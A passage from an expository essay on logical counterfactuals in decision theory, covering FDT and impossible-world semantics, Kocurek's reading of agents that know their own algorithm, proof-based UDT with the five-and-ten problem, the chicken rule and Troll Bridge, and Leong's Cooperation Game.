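In the first world, the predictor's working computer returned something other than the value of the function it computed. In the second, her notes and the contents of the box differ from the actual ones. If closeness means keeping the past as it was, as it does for most ordinary counterfactuals, the first world is closer and the FDT agent should two-box. FDT's defenders need closeness to depend more on the match between a function and the computers that run it than on the contents of a box. That view is reasonable, but it does not follow from Nolan's semantics or Bjerring's. It would also be circular to adopt the view just because it recommends one-boxing and then cite the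 semantics as support for one-boxing.

The change also has to stay local, because the agent still needs $1,000,000 and $1,000 to add up to $1,001,000. Nolan expects the nearest impossible worlds to be orderly, with only isolated anomalies. If he proved that π is rational and became rich as a result, he would own more than five dollars' worth of property, since the mathematical impossibility would not affect finance. For FDT, the change to the function must affect the predictor's computer but not the arithmetic of the payouts.

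The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five readings of the false statement "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336". If it is taken literally and the rest of arithmetic stays the same, two subtractions lead to 0 ≠ 0. It could also mean that addition has an exception for this one pair of numbers, in which case 1 + 6288 + 1047 might still be 7336. Or "1048" could name a different number, in which case no fact about quantities changes. A supposition about a decision function is just as ambiguous, since the function might have an exception at one input or follow a different procedure throughout. Only a different procedure might give a reason to expect a change in a near-twin who faces a slightly different input.

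The post suggests avoiding the comparison by discarding every supposed output that leads to a contradiction, which would leave only the act that FDT actually recommends. But a program written to two-box would pass the same test, because "my output is 'two-box'" is the supposition consistent with its code. The test identifies what a program does, but an agent also needs to know whether that act is a good one.

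Nolan and Bjerring both rely on people's practical grasp of similarity, which varies with the conversation. A program lacks this grasp unless its designers build it in or the program learns it. The designers have little philosophical work to draw on. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* finds few detailed accounts of counterpossibles that use impossible worlds, and argues that one of them, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, has a counterintuitive result.

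### Kocurek on agents that know their own algorithm

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek asks whether FDT needs counterpossibles in the first place. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is a causal decision theorist who grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He states the theory like this:

FDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) × V(a, s)

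Δ is the decision situation, which consists of the agent's probabilities, options and values. The agent's decision algorithm, δ, assigns a value to each option *x* in that situation, so "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a" means that *a* gets the highest value. V(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*. P(s ‖ B) is the probability of *s* on the subjunctive supposition that B. For simplicity, Kocurek treats this as the probability that *s* would hold if B did. CDT uses the same formula, with B as the proposition that the agent does *a*.

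Whether the supposition "my decision algorithm ranks two-boxing highest" involves anything impossible depends on what "my decision algorithm" refers to. The sentence "the winning number could have been even" is ambiguous in the same way. If 7 won, the sentence is true when "the winning number" means whichever number wins (the *de dicto* reading) and false when it means 7 (the *de re* reading). Similarly, the supposition about the algorithm is counterpossible only if "my decision algorithm" means the particular function that the agent actually uses. Read *de dicto*, it is true at possible worlds where the agent uses a different algorithm that ranks two-boxing highest.

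Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading, which resembles Schwarz's proposal, gives FDT's defenders the verdicts they want. An agent with a two-boxing algorithm would have faced a different prediction, so FDT still recommends one-boxing. The reading also gives the expected results in two other standard cases. In Smoking Lesion, a brain lesion that some people are born with causes both smoking and cancer. The agent's algorithm did not cause the lesion, so she may as well smoke. In Death in Damascus, a traveler knows that Death has already written down where to find him tomorrow. The entry would match whatever his algorithm recommended, so fleeing to Aleppo would not save him, and he should stay in Damascus and have a quiet evening.

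The two readings come to the same thing, given some modest assumptions, only for an agent that satisfies what Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

Here δ̂ means "whichever algorithm I use" and δ is the one the agent actually uses. Such an agent is certain that it would still be using δ even if its algorithm ranked *a* highest. Kocurek thinks people rarely meet this condition, because they don't know what their decision algorithm is. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who learns hers from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain he would follow his favorite theory whatever it recommended. The most important exception is artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code and which Soares and Fallenstein had in mind when they worked on the theory. Kocurek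 says Counterfactual Robustness may be reasonable for these agents, and FDT then has to deal with counterpossibles directly.

This last step has a gap, because an agent that reads its source code learns which algorithm it uses, but not which one it would be using if its output were different. The agent could know its code and still think, "If my algorithm had recommended two boxes, my programmers would have written a different one." Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition favors that answer, because a world with different code is possible and a world where the same code gives another output is not. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness violates Nolan's condition.

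The *de dicto* reading also has the same trouble with the twin prisoner's dilemma as Schwarz's proposal, since it doesn't make the twin's algorithm change along with the agent's. Programs are easy to copy, so artificial agents may face this problem more often than people do.

Kocurek then argues that counterpossibles are manageable even for agents that need them, and responds to Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities. Suppose that P is both true and not true. P and not-P then both seem to have probability 1, although the probability of not-P should be 1 minus the probability of P. Kocurek replies that "not" has two meanings here, the agent's and that of the theorist who states the laws of probability. An agent can give probability 1 to a contradiction in its own sense of "not", while the theorist's classical "not" still obeys the usual laws.

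This gives FDT a coherent probability function, but the agent still needs to know which probabilities to use. Kocurek grants that there may be no single measure of closeness for every case, and suggests that artificial agents could learn through ordinary machine learning which measures lead to the best outcomes in typical scenarios. Like the robot that plays against its own simulation, such an agent would probably learn to treat the prediction as varying with its output. Kocurek still wants an account of how an agent should judge these probabilities, and he looks for one in how people reinterpret words.

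### Supposing that words meant something else

People sometimes say that Pluto would still be a planet if astronomers had voted differently in 2006. They are using "planet" with the meaning it would then have had, and don't think the vote changed Pluto itself. In *Against Conventional Wisdom*, Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) argue that counterfactuals can shift linguistic conventions in this way. In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak extend the idea to counterlogicals, which are counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents. On their view, "if the law of excluded middle failed" shifts the interpretation of words such as "not" and "or" so that the antecedent describes something possible.

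Kocurek and Jerzak's approach has the advantage of keeping more of the logic of counterfactuals. Nolan concedes that almost every principle about counterfactuals fails for some sufficiently strange antecedent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kocurek and Jerzak avoid this problem. However, Nolan rejects the idea that logicians who disagree are always using words differently. He thinks some of them mean the same thing by "not" and disagree about how it works.

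An agent choosing a box can make "A(x) = 2" true by letting "2" mean what "1" means now, but that doesn't change the box. Kocurek's method is more flexible because it evaluates a conditional at pairs of an interpretation and a world, so the world can vary too. The agent could pick a pair where "A" refers to a two-boxing program and the predictor examined that program. This gives the right payoff, but only because the program changed, which the agent could have supposed without reinterpreting anything. The agent could also pick a pair where "A" refers to a two-boxing program but the predictor examined the old one. Kocurek acknowledges that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, so the problem of closeness remains, now as a problem of choosing between pairs.

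### Reasoning that has to stop in time

Some critics think impossible worlds are unsuitable for making choices however one measures closeness. If A's code takes forty steps to output 1, an agent that supposes A(x) = 2 can infer in a few steps that the predictor who ran A on x also got 2, and conclude that the closed box is empty. But if the agent then traces the code, it finds that A(x) = 1, and by explosion it can derive any payoff. The agent gets a sensible answer only by stopping early, so a faster or more thorough reasoner would do worse, and the result could depend on which inferences it makes first. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor would replace these incoherent worlds with ones that contain a different program.

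In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, the LessWrong user Bunthut tries to make the stopping point less arbitrary by treating sentences as points in a network and inferences as the links between them. Bunthut suggests that short chains of reasoning may give intuitive answers because the supposition is closer to its consequences than to the axioms that refute it. Reversing only the supposed sentence is not enough, since the old proofs can go around it through its double negation. Bunthut therefore reverses a set of sentences that every proof of the original must pass through, so that the agent can go on reasoning without rederiving it. But Bunthut could not find a rule for choosing the set and suspected that the choice might depend on the context.

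Nolan has a good reply to the critics, which is that an impossible world need not include everything that someone could derive from a supposition. At the closest world where A(x) = 2, one of the forty steps fails, so A(x) = 1 need not be true there and no contradiction arises. But to work out what that world is like, the agent must know which inferences fail there. Nolan thinks that reasoning about such worlds is often justified without being formally valid, and that it takes judgement. A program would need a rule in place of that judgement, one that blocks the trace but allows the inference about the predictor.

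Paraconsistent logics offer another way out, because in them a contradiction does not imply everything. The usual derivation of an arbitrary conclusion from a contradiction relies on disjunctive syllogism, the rule that lets you infer Q from "P or Q" and "not P", and many paraconsistent logics drop it. An agent using one of these logics would no longer have to stop early to avoid explosion. It could trace all forty steps and accept both A(x) = 1 and A(x) = 2 without being forced to conclude that the box contains a round square.

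The agent could still derive $0 = $1,000,000 from A(x) = 1 and A(x) = 2 by arithmetic, without using explosion. It could also give up the rule that lets it replace one side of an equation with the other, but it used that rule to infer that the predictor's run of A returned 2. Without disjunctive syllogism, the agent could not infer that the box is empty from knowing that it is either full or empty and that it is not full.

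Even if a cleverly designed logic avoided all this, the agent would still have accepted both outputs, so it could infer both that the predictor forecast two-boxing and that she forecast one-boxing. To get a single payoff, it would have to set one of these conclusions aside. Nolan argues more generally that people can reason about what would happen if any given logical principle failed, so a logic that was safe for every impossible supposition would have hardly any principles left.

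He also gives the example of someone who asks what would have happened if Japan had tried to invade Australia in the Second World War. She may assume that Melbourne is on the south coast, but not that the Australian military never detected a landing in force, although both are true. She cannot tell from logic alone which fact to keep, since an undetected invasion is not a contradiction. Similarly, an agent that supposes A(x) = 2 has to keep the fact that the predictor ran A on x and give up the fact that the predictor wrote down "one-box". A paraconsistent logic determines what follows from each set of premises, but the agent still has to choose the set.

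## What the agent has not yet proved

The proof-based account keeps classical logic without requiring a choice about which facts to give up. It counts an action as possible for an agent as long as the agent has no proof that it will not take that action. A program that will in fact two-box can therefore derive informative consequences of one-boxing as long as it cannot prove that it will two-box. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* presents proof search as an alternative to FDT-style graphs, with the advantage that nobody has to specify the graph's dependencies first.

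### Choosing by proof

Most versions of the account use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what programs do. Let A be the agent's program, and let U be a program for the whole situation, which calls A and returns the payoff. The agent has the code of both and follows two steps:

1. For each available action *a*, search for a proof in PA of a sentence of the form "A() = a → U() = u", where *u* is some payoff.
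2. Take the action with the highest proved *u*.

The arrow is the material conditional. This procedure is a form of updateless decision theory, and researchers call it proof-based UDT. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, applies it to this version of Newcomb's problem, where 1 means one-boxing and 2 means two-boxing:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
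    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call to A is the prediction, and the second is the choice. If A() = 1, the second line of the program puts $1,000,000 in the closed box and the third line pays out that box alone, so A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000. If A() = 2, the closed box is empty and the program pays out both boxes, so A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. An agent that finds these two proofs takes one box. There is no similar proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, because that payoff would require the first call to return 1 and the second to return 2.

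Neither proof depends on how A works, and nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. If PA can prove that the predictor's code is equivalent to A, it can also prove that the forecast will match the choice, even if the code looks nothing like A. This replaces part of what Dai left to the agent's mathematical intuition. It does not help when the predictor runs a program that merely resembles A. It also does not help when the predictor errs at random 1% of the time, because no single payoff then follows from the choice.

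### The five-and-ten problem

These two proofs exist, but the agent might find others first. Once PA proves that A() is not *a*, it also proves "A() = a → U() = u" for every *u*, because a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The agent could then reject a good action because of a payoff unrelated to that action.

The standard illustration is an agent that wants money and may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. *Embedded Agency* gives this version:

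```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    search for a proof of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"  with x > y
    if the search finds one: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent always takes the $5 if it searches long enough for a proof, even though it takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is the better choice.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In words, if PA can prove that P is true if P is provable, then PA can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "PA proves P":

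□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though □P → P just means that a PA proof of P can be trusted. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then proving □P → P amounts to proving that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then also prove that 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

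In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. So A() = 5, and the code of U gives U() = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A() = 5, it is false that A() = 10. The second half of P is therefore true as well, because its "if" part is false.
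5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. Lines 1 to 4 use only the code of A and U, which PA can analyse, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

For an agent with a time limit, "provable" has to mean "provable within the limit". A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length gives the same result if the limit is high enough.

The agent's reasoning contains no logical error, and P is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and that conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5. Researchers call this a spurious proof and the conditional about the $10 a spurious counterfactual. More experience would not correct the agent, because it never takes the $10 and so never finds out what would happen.

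This agent treats the two bills differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. An agent could instead look for a proof of what each bill yields and compare the amounts. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that such an agent can still take the $5 if it knows enough about the order of its own search. For instance, it might know that it would find any proof that the $10 yields nothing before any proof that the $10 yields some other amount.

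Searching for proofs from shortest to longest solves the original problem, since proving that each bill is worth its face value takes only a line or two. But in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev points out that this can fail if U runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof has to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it because it depends only on the agent not taking the $10. The spurious proof may therefore be shorter. If the calculation ended with a payout of $0 instead, the $5 would be the right choice, but the agent would still take it because of the same spurious proof.

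### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, who developed the approach with Slepnev, proposed adding a step before the search for payoffs, in which the agent immediately takes *a* if PA proves that A() is not *a*. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it has no such proof. This also rules out proofs of spurious payoffs, such as a proof that taking the $10 yields $0. PA can prove from the code of U that taking the $10 yields $10, so together the two proofs would imply that the agent does not take the $10.

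In the argument above, the rule changes line 2. If PA proved P, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent would take the $10 and P would be false. PA can no longer derive □P → P, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

Slepnev proves that an agent with the chicken rule one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The proof assumes that PA is sound, so it cannot be carried out in PA. Someone who trusts PA can therefore know what the agent will do even though the agent cannot prove it. Since PA cannot refute "A() = 2", adding it to PA's axioms gives a consistent theory in which two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent can therefore suppose that it two-boxes without an impossible world or a special logic.

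This ignorance would not be possible if A were an ordinary program, because PA could prove A's output by tracing its steps. Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. The agent uses it to find out whether a sentence has a proof. No program can do what the oracle does, so PA cannot simply trace A's steps. A real agent, without the oracle, would have to limit the length of its proofs, and the chicken rule would protect it only from proofs within that limit. Slepnev objects that nothing in the decision problem determines what the limit should be.

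Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. But one of his results makes the rule harder to avoid, at least for an agent that knows its search order. The result concerns an agent that tests the possible payoffs for each action in some order and keeps the first one it can prove. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, it would also prove every payoff for that action, and the agent would keep whichever payoff it tested first. If that was the highest possible payoff, the agent would take the action and PA would have proved a falsehood. Testing the highest payoffs first therefore works like the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best outcome whatever the actions' actual payoffs are.

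Soares and Fallenstein use this order in their version of proof-based UDT. Their procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that PA proves would lead to the current outcome.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat discovered a problem in which the chicken rule does not prevent a strange conclusion. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In this case, a bad reason means that the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

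| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The argument needs only a simple agent that crosses if PA proves "if I cross, U = +10" and otherwise stays. This agent has a built-in chicken rule, because if PA proved that it would stay, PA would also prove every conditional about crossing, including "if I cross, U = +10", and the agent would cross.

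Let Q be "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves Q and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields +10. So PA proves that crossing yields both −10 and +10, and hence that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also check the proof that crossing yields +10, and it knows from the agent's code that the agent crosses if there is such a proof. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
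4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem, it proves Q.

The agent concludes that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it doesn't cross. But nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, and if it is, the troll would not blow up the bridge.

One response is that the agent is right. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe. That would amount to a proof that PA is consistent, and only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should therefore expect an explosion. Demski accepts that an agent that acts only on proof has to stay, since it can never prove that the bridge is safe. But he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode, because the agent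 reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it should be unsure what would happen.

Demski compares the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She thinks only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she rejects the winning move. In the discussion of his post, Demski conceded that this inference can be sensible if she has another reason to think the move is a sign of poor play. The inference is circular if her only objection to the move is that she would bungle the ones after it, and her only reason to expect this is that she made the move.

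The proof-based agent arguably has another reason to stay, because it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. An agent that uses probabilities does not have this reason, since it could treat the troll as a small risk. But Demski shows that if it also follows a chicken rule, a similar proof makes it certain that crossing would cause an explosion, and it refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. Its refusal is therefore better evidence than the proof-based agent's that the reasoning is at fault.

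### Blocking the troll's proof

Eisenstat's own account of the problem, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, locates the mistake in the inference from the crossing to the success of the proof search. The search causes the crossing, so this inference runs backward from effect to cause. In a causal graph, Pearl's do operator would prevent it by cutting the links into the agent's act. If the agent could do the same with logical facts, it could suppose that it crosses without concluding that its logic had failed. But it would first need a graph of which logical facts count as causes of which others, and FDT still lacks a method for constructing one.

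Eisenstat devised the example to test a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, that the length of proofs could determine which counterfactuals are true. Suppose that PA has a short proof of "if A, then B" but only a much longer proof of "if A, then not B", or none. Garrabrant conjectured that, in that case, B would happen if A were true. This would make precise the idea that short chains of reasoning give intuitive answers.

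Eisenstat's counterexample limits the agent's search to proofs of length *n*. The backward argument is short, since its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, which is roughly the number of digits in *n*. Any proof that crossing is safe must be longer than *n*, because the agent would find a shorter one and cross, and PA would then be inconsistent. By Garrabrant's test, the explosion is therefore the real consequence of crossing. Requiring a bigger difference in length would not help, because raising *n* can make the gap between the two proofs arbitrarily large.

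The agent could also stop thinking before it reaches the troublesome proof, or discard the proof afterward. Commenters on *Troll Bridge* proposed both. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when many of its other conclusions are still unreliable. An agent that discards a conclusion may also reach it again in the same way unless something else in its reasoning has changed.

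Demski prefers to let the agent learn what its actions lead to. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges could expect +10 from the next one, even though its logic implies −10. This works only if the agent's expectations about an action are allowed to differ from what it can prove about that action. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski worries that loosening the connection between expectations and logic is unprincipled. If someone later improved the agent's reasoning by tightening that connection, the agent would make worse decisions.

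Giving up the chicken rule would not solve the problem either, because the rule blocks spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. He concludes that without the rule, something else must exclude those proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals, which proof-based UDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Counterfactual nonrealism

Even if proof-based UDT could overcome these problems, it would leave open whether the agent's conditionals describe anything beyond its own ignorance. Jessica Taylor describes a view called counterfactual nonrealism, on which they do not. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While the agent is deciding, it doesn't know which action it will take, so it can consider what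 would follow from each. Once it knows, every material conditional about an action it did not take is vacuously true.

Taylor illustrates the view with a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later runs a simulation of the code, which also outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken Y, and it wonders how that could be true if its code always outputs X. A nonrealist answers that the robot could have taken Y only in the sense that it had not yet worked out what it would do. This answer doesn't require a world in which the same code outputs Y.

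On this view, whether an action is open depends on who is asking and how much they have computed. This awkward consequence led Taylor to abandon the view in favor of supposing a different program. Suppose a program is still deliberating about Newcomb's problem, and an observer with a faster computer has already worked out that it will two-box. The program can use the conditional "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000" to compare its options. For the observer, that conditional is vacuous, and so is "if it one-boxes, it gets nothing", so she has no basis for telling the program that it is about to make a mistake. Once the program knows what it did, it will have no basis for regret either.

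Soares and Fallenstein give an example of such an evaluation going wrong. A program can output High, Med or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, but its code always outputs Low. High would have been best. Their procedure tries to prove that one of the outputs leads to a payoff of 3. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that outputting Med leads to 3, and if the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The procedure avoids this error when it evaluates its own choice, because the chicken rule keeps that choice unprovable, but the rule does not prevent the error when the procedure evaluates a program that always outputs Low.

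A nonrealist could accept that people with different knowledge will judge a choice differently, just as people who have seen different forecasts disagree about the chance of rain. But people can usually settle the disagreement about rain by sharing what they know. Here, the better-informed observer has less to say about the alternatives, and she would still have no use for the program's conditionals if it told her everything it had worked out.

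Demski replied to Taylor that material conditionals are the wrong way to express nonrealism, and that conditional beliefs would suit it better. The two can differ even when the agent is not yet certain what it will do. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem is 99% sure it will take the $5 and knows that both bills are genuine. The material conditional "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10, so the agent must give it a probability of 99%. But the agent's conditional probability of getting $0 given that it takes the $10 is zero, because it knows the bill is genuine.

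Research on other problems has similarly moved from proofs to probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent will preserve its own properties over time. They report that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and they sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility instead.

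If the agent computes conditional beliefs in the usual way, the difficulty remains, because they are undefined for any action it is sure it won't take. Demski also thinks conditional probabilities defined this way are too similar to material conditionals to stop the Troll Bridge proof. He would follow the philosopher Alan Hájek in treating conditional probability as basic, so it can have a value even when the action has probability zero. An agent could then be certain that it will take the $5 and still expect to get $10 if it takes the $10. Demski claims such an agent can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

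The new freedom also allows bad expectations, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 could just as consistently expect the $10 bill to be worthless. Learning from experience, as Demski suggests, would correct this if the agent sometimes took the $10, but an agent that expects the bill to be worthless has no reason to take it.

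## The claim that logical counterfactuals describe the agent's knowledge

According to counterfactual nonrealism, an agent seems to have alternatives because it has not yet worked out what it will do. Chris Leong, who writes on LessWrong, thinks the agent's knowledge also determines what else changes when it supposes a different choice. Leong (2018) argues in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* that logical counterfactuals are more about an agent's state of knowledge than about the physical state of the universe.

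### The Cooperation Game

Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 10, and every other combination pays both of them nothing. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Player 2 doesn't know this at the start, but before choosing she receives one of two messages:

- **The same-choice message:** she will inevitably make the same decision as Player 1.
- **The A message:** Player 1 will definitely choose A.

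She then compares her two options:

| | After the same-choice message | After the A message |
|---|---|---|
| If she chooses A | Player 1 chooses A, and she gets 10 | Player 1 chooses A, and she gets 10 |
| If she chooses B | Player 1 chooses B, and she gets 0 | Player 1 chooses A, and she gets 0 |

Both players choose A whichever message Player 2 receives, so both messages are true in either case. An honest sender could send either one without changing anything about Player 1, including what Player 1 knows. But when Player 2 considers B, the message that both players make the same choice leads her to suppose that Player 1 would choose B too, while the message that Player 1 chooses A leads her to treat Player 1's choice as fixed.

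Leong's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The two versions of the game are physically the same, apart from the message that Player 2 receives.
2. After the same-choice message, Player 2 is right to suppose that Player 1 would choose B if she did. After the A message, she is right to suppose that Player 1 would still choose A.
3. If the physical facts about Player 1 settled how Player 1's choice varies with hers, the right supposition would be the same in both versions.
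4. So those facts do not settle it, and Player 2's knowledge must do at least some of the work.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) adds a version in which the players receive different messages. A predictor knows that each player will choose A after either message. One player learns that the other will choose A, and the second learns that their choices will match. Only the player who learns about the match sees the two choices as dependent on each other. One would expect this difference if subjunctive dependence belongs to each player's model of the game. It is odd if the dependence is a fact about the players, because the relation should then be the same from either side, as it is for two calculators that compute the same sum.

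Leong's game doesn't require the players to be copies, or even programs. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* points out that two agents can make different choices in the same situation without any logical contradiction. So the game involves logical counterfactuals only if we add that the players are programs with fixed code. "Player 2 chooses B" is then logically false after either message, and the four steps still hold.

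### When the message changes the best choice

Player 2 chooses A after both messages, so one might suspect that the difference in what she supposes has no practical importance. The following variant, which is not Leong's, removes that suspicion by changing her payoffs:

| | Player 1 chooses A | Player 1 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Player 2 chooses B | 12 | 5 |

Player 1 will still choose A. After the same-choice message, Player 2 expects 10 from A and 5 from B, so she chooses A. After the A message, she expects 10 from A and 12 from B, so she chooses B.

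These payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so a CDT agent would choose B after either message. She would reject step 2 of the argument and say that Player 1's choice stays fixed in both versions, whatever the message says. Leong avoids this objection by stipulating that Player 2 is a "rational timeless agent". The phrase comes from timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT in which an agent treats matching choices as varying together. The Cooperation Game therefore can't persuade a causal decision theorist that the choices vary together. It is an argument about how people who already accept this dependence should understand it.

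Unlike the original game, the variant also doesn't guarantee that the players' choices match, because Player 2 chooses B if she receives the A message. The same-choice message is true only if she receives it and acts on it, so the match looks less inevitable than the message implies.

### What the same-choice message tells her

"Inevitably" might already assert the dependence that Leong wants to explain. The message could mean that Player 1 would choose the same option as Player 2, whichever she chose. In that case, the sender has told her the counterfactual, so it isn't surprising that she uses it, and the game shows only that people with different information about a dependence reason differently. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent inside a problem can't observe the function by which its environment depends on it. On this reading, the sender tells Player 2 about a dependence that an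 agent normally has to work out.

The message could instead mean only that the two choices will in fact match. Player 2 can still infer that if she chooses B, so does Player 1. But this is an indicative conditional, like the one about Oswald, and few dispute that indicative conditionals depend on what the speaker knows.

The difference matters in the variant. Suppose that Player 2 receives the same-choice message, and consider two ways in which it could be true:

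- **Player 1 is a copy of Player 2.** Both run the same program on the same input. If the program's output were B, both would choose B and Player 2 would get 5, so she is right to choose A.
- **Player 1 is a one-line program that always returns A.** The sender predicted that Player 2 would choose A after reading the message, and therefore knew that the message would be true. Player 2 gets 10, but B would have paid 12. The players match only because she believed that they would.

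Player 2 knows the same things in both cases, so according to the knowledge account she should choose A in both. An observer who can read Player 1's code will say that choosing A was a mistake in the case of the one-line program.

Leong can reply that the observer knows more and so evaluates a different counterfactual. We don't usually blame people for acting sensibly on what they knew. Someone who carries an umbrella because of a reliable forecast of rain hasn't reasoned badly if the day turns out dry.

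This is a fair defense of Player 2's choice, but it doesn't show that the dependence isn't a fact about the world. The observer can say whether Player 1's choice would have changed because she knows more about how Player 1 works. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the whole example on these terms, since they leave open how an FDT agent identifies what subjunctively depends on her decision procedure. They could treat the two messages as evidence about the dependence, though misleading evidence in the case of the one-line program.

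*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* suggests a middle position, using an electrical circuit as its example. A short summary of each component's electrical properties is enough to answer any question about what a voltage or current measurement would show. No such summary exists for a mixed list of questions about a few voltages, the masses of some components, and the remainder when you divide the number of protons in a wire by 3. People choose which model to use, but the circuit determines which models answer many questions accurately from little information. Similarly, Player 2's model may be her own, but Player 1's code makes some models much better than others. This claim is weaker than Leong's, but the Cooperation Game doesn't support anything stronger.

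A commenter on Leong's post objected that the two messages create two different games. In game theory, a game is a tree of possible moves with payoffs at the ends. The same-choice message removes every branch where the players differ, and the A message removes every branch where Player 1 chooses B. Each of the resulting trees has an obvious best choice, so the puzzle disappears. The commenter added that choices and agents are idealisations that don't appear in fundamental physics, so there is no further fact about which decision theory is correct.

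Leong could agree with most of this, since Player 2 uses her information to decide which tree to draw. Another commenter, who thought their views were close, similarly listed the outcomes still possible after each message and picked the best. A further commenter replied that even if no decision theory is the true one, some mathematics may be more useful than others to build into an AI. But the objection weakens step 1, because if the guarantee of a match is a rule of the game, the two versions differ in more than what Player 2 has heard.

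### Whether determinism matters

Leong also argues more broadly that nothing else was possible given precisely what happened, so talk about alternatives has to be about what somebody knows.

One commenter objected that this follows only if the world is deterministic, which is a question for physicists rather than decision theorists. If more than one thing can really happen, some counterfactuals describe real possibilities. A second commenter mentioned the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which "possible" could mean "happens in at least one timeline", but thought Leong's conclusion would still hold because an agent would be uncertain about which timeline it was in.

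The most useful reply used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Because the Game of Life can run any computation, a person can build a computer inside the grid that has an exact, compressed description of the whole grid, including itself. Nothing in that world happens by chance, but anyone who wanted the computer to make good decisions would still need to explain how it should compare its options, based on what it knows or can infer.

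Chance wouldn't provide the right alternatives anyway, since a stray cosmic ray can change what a robot does without changing what its program outputs. The same questions also arise in an indeterministic world, because people there can build computers that almost always follow their code.

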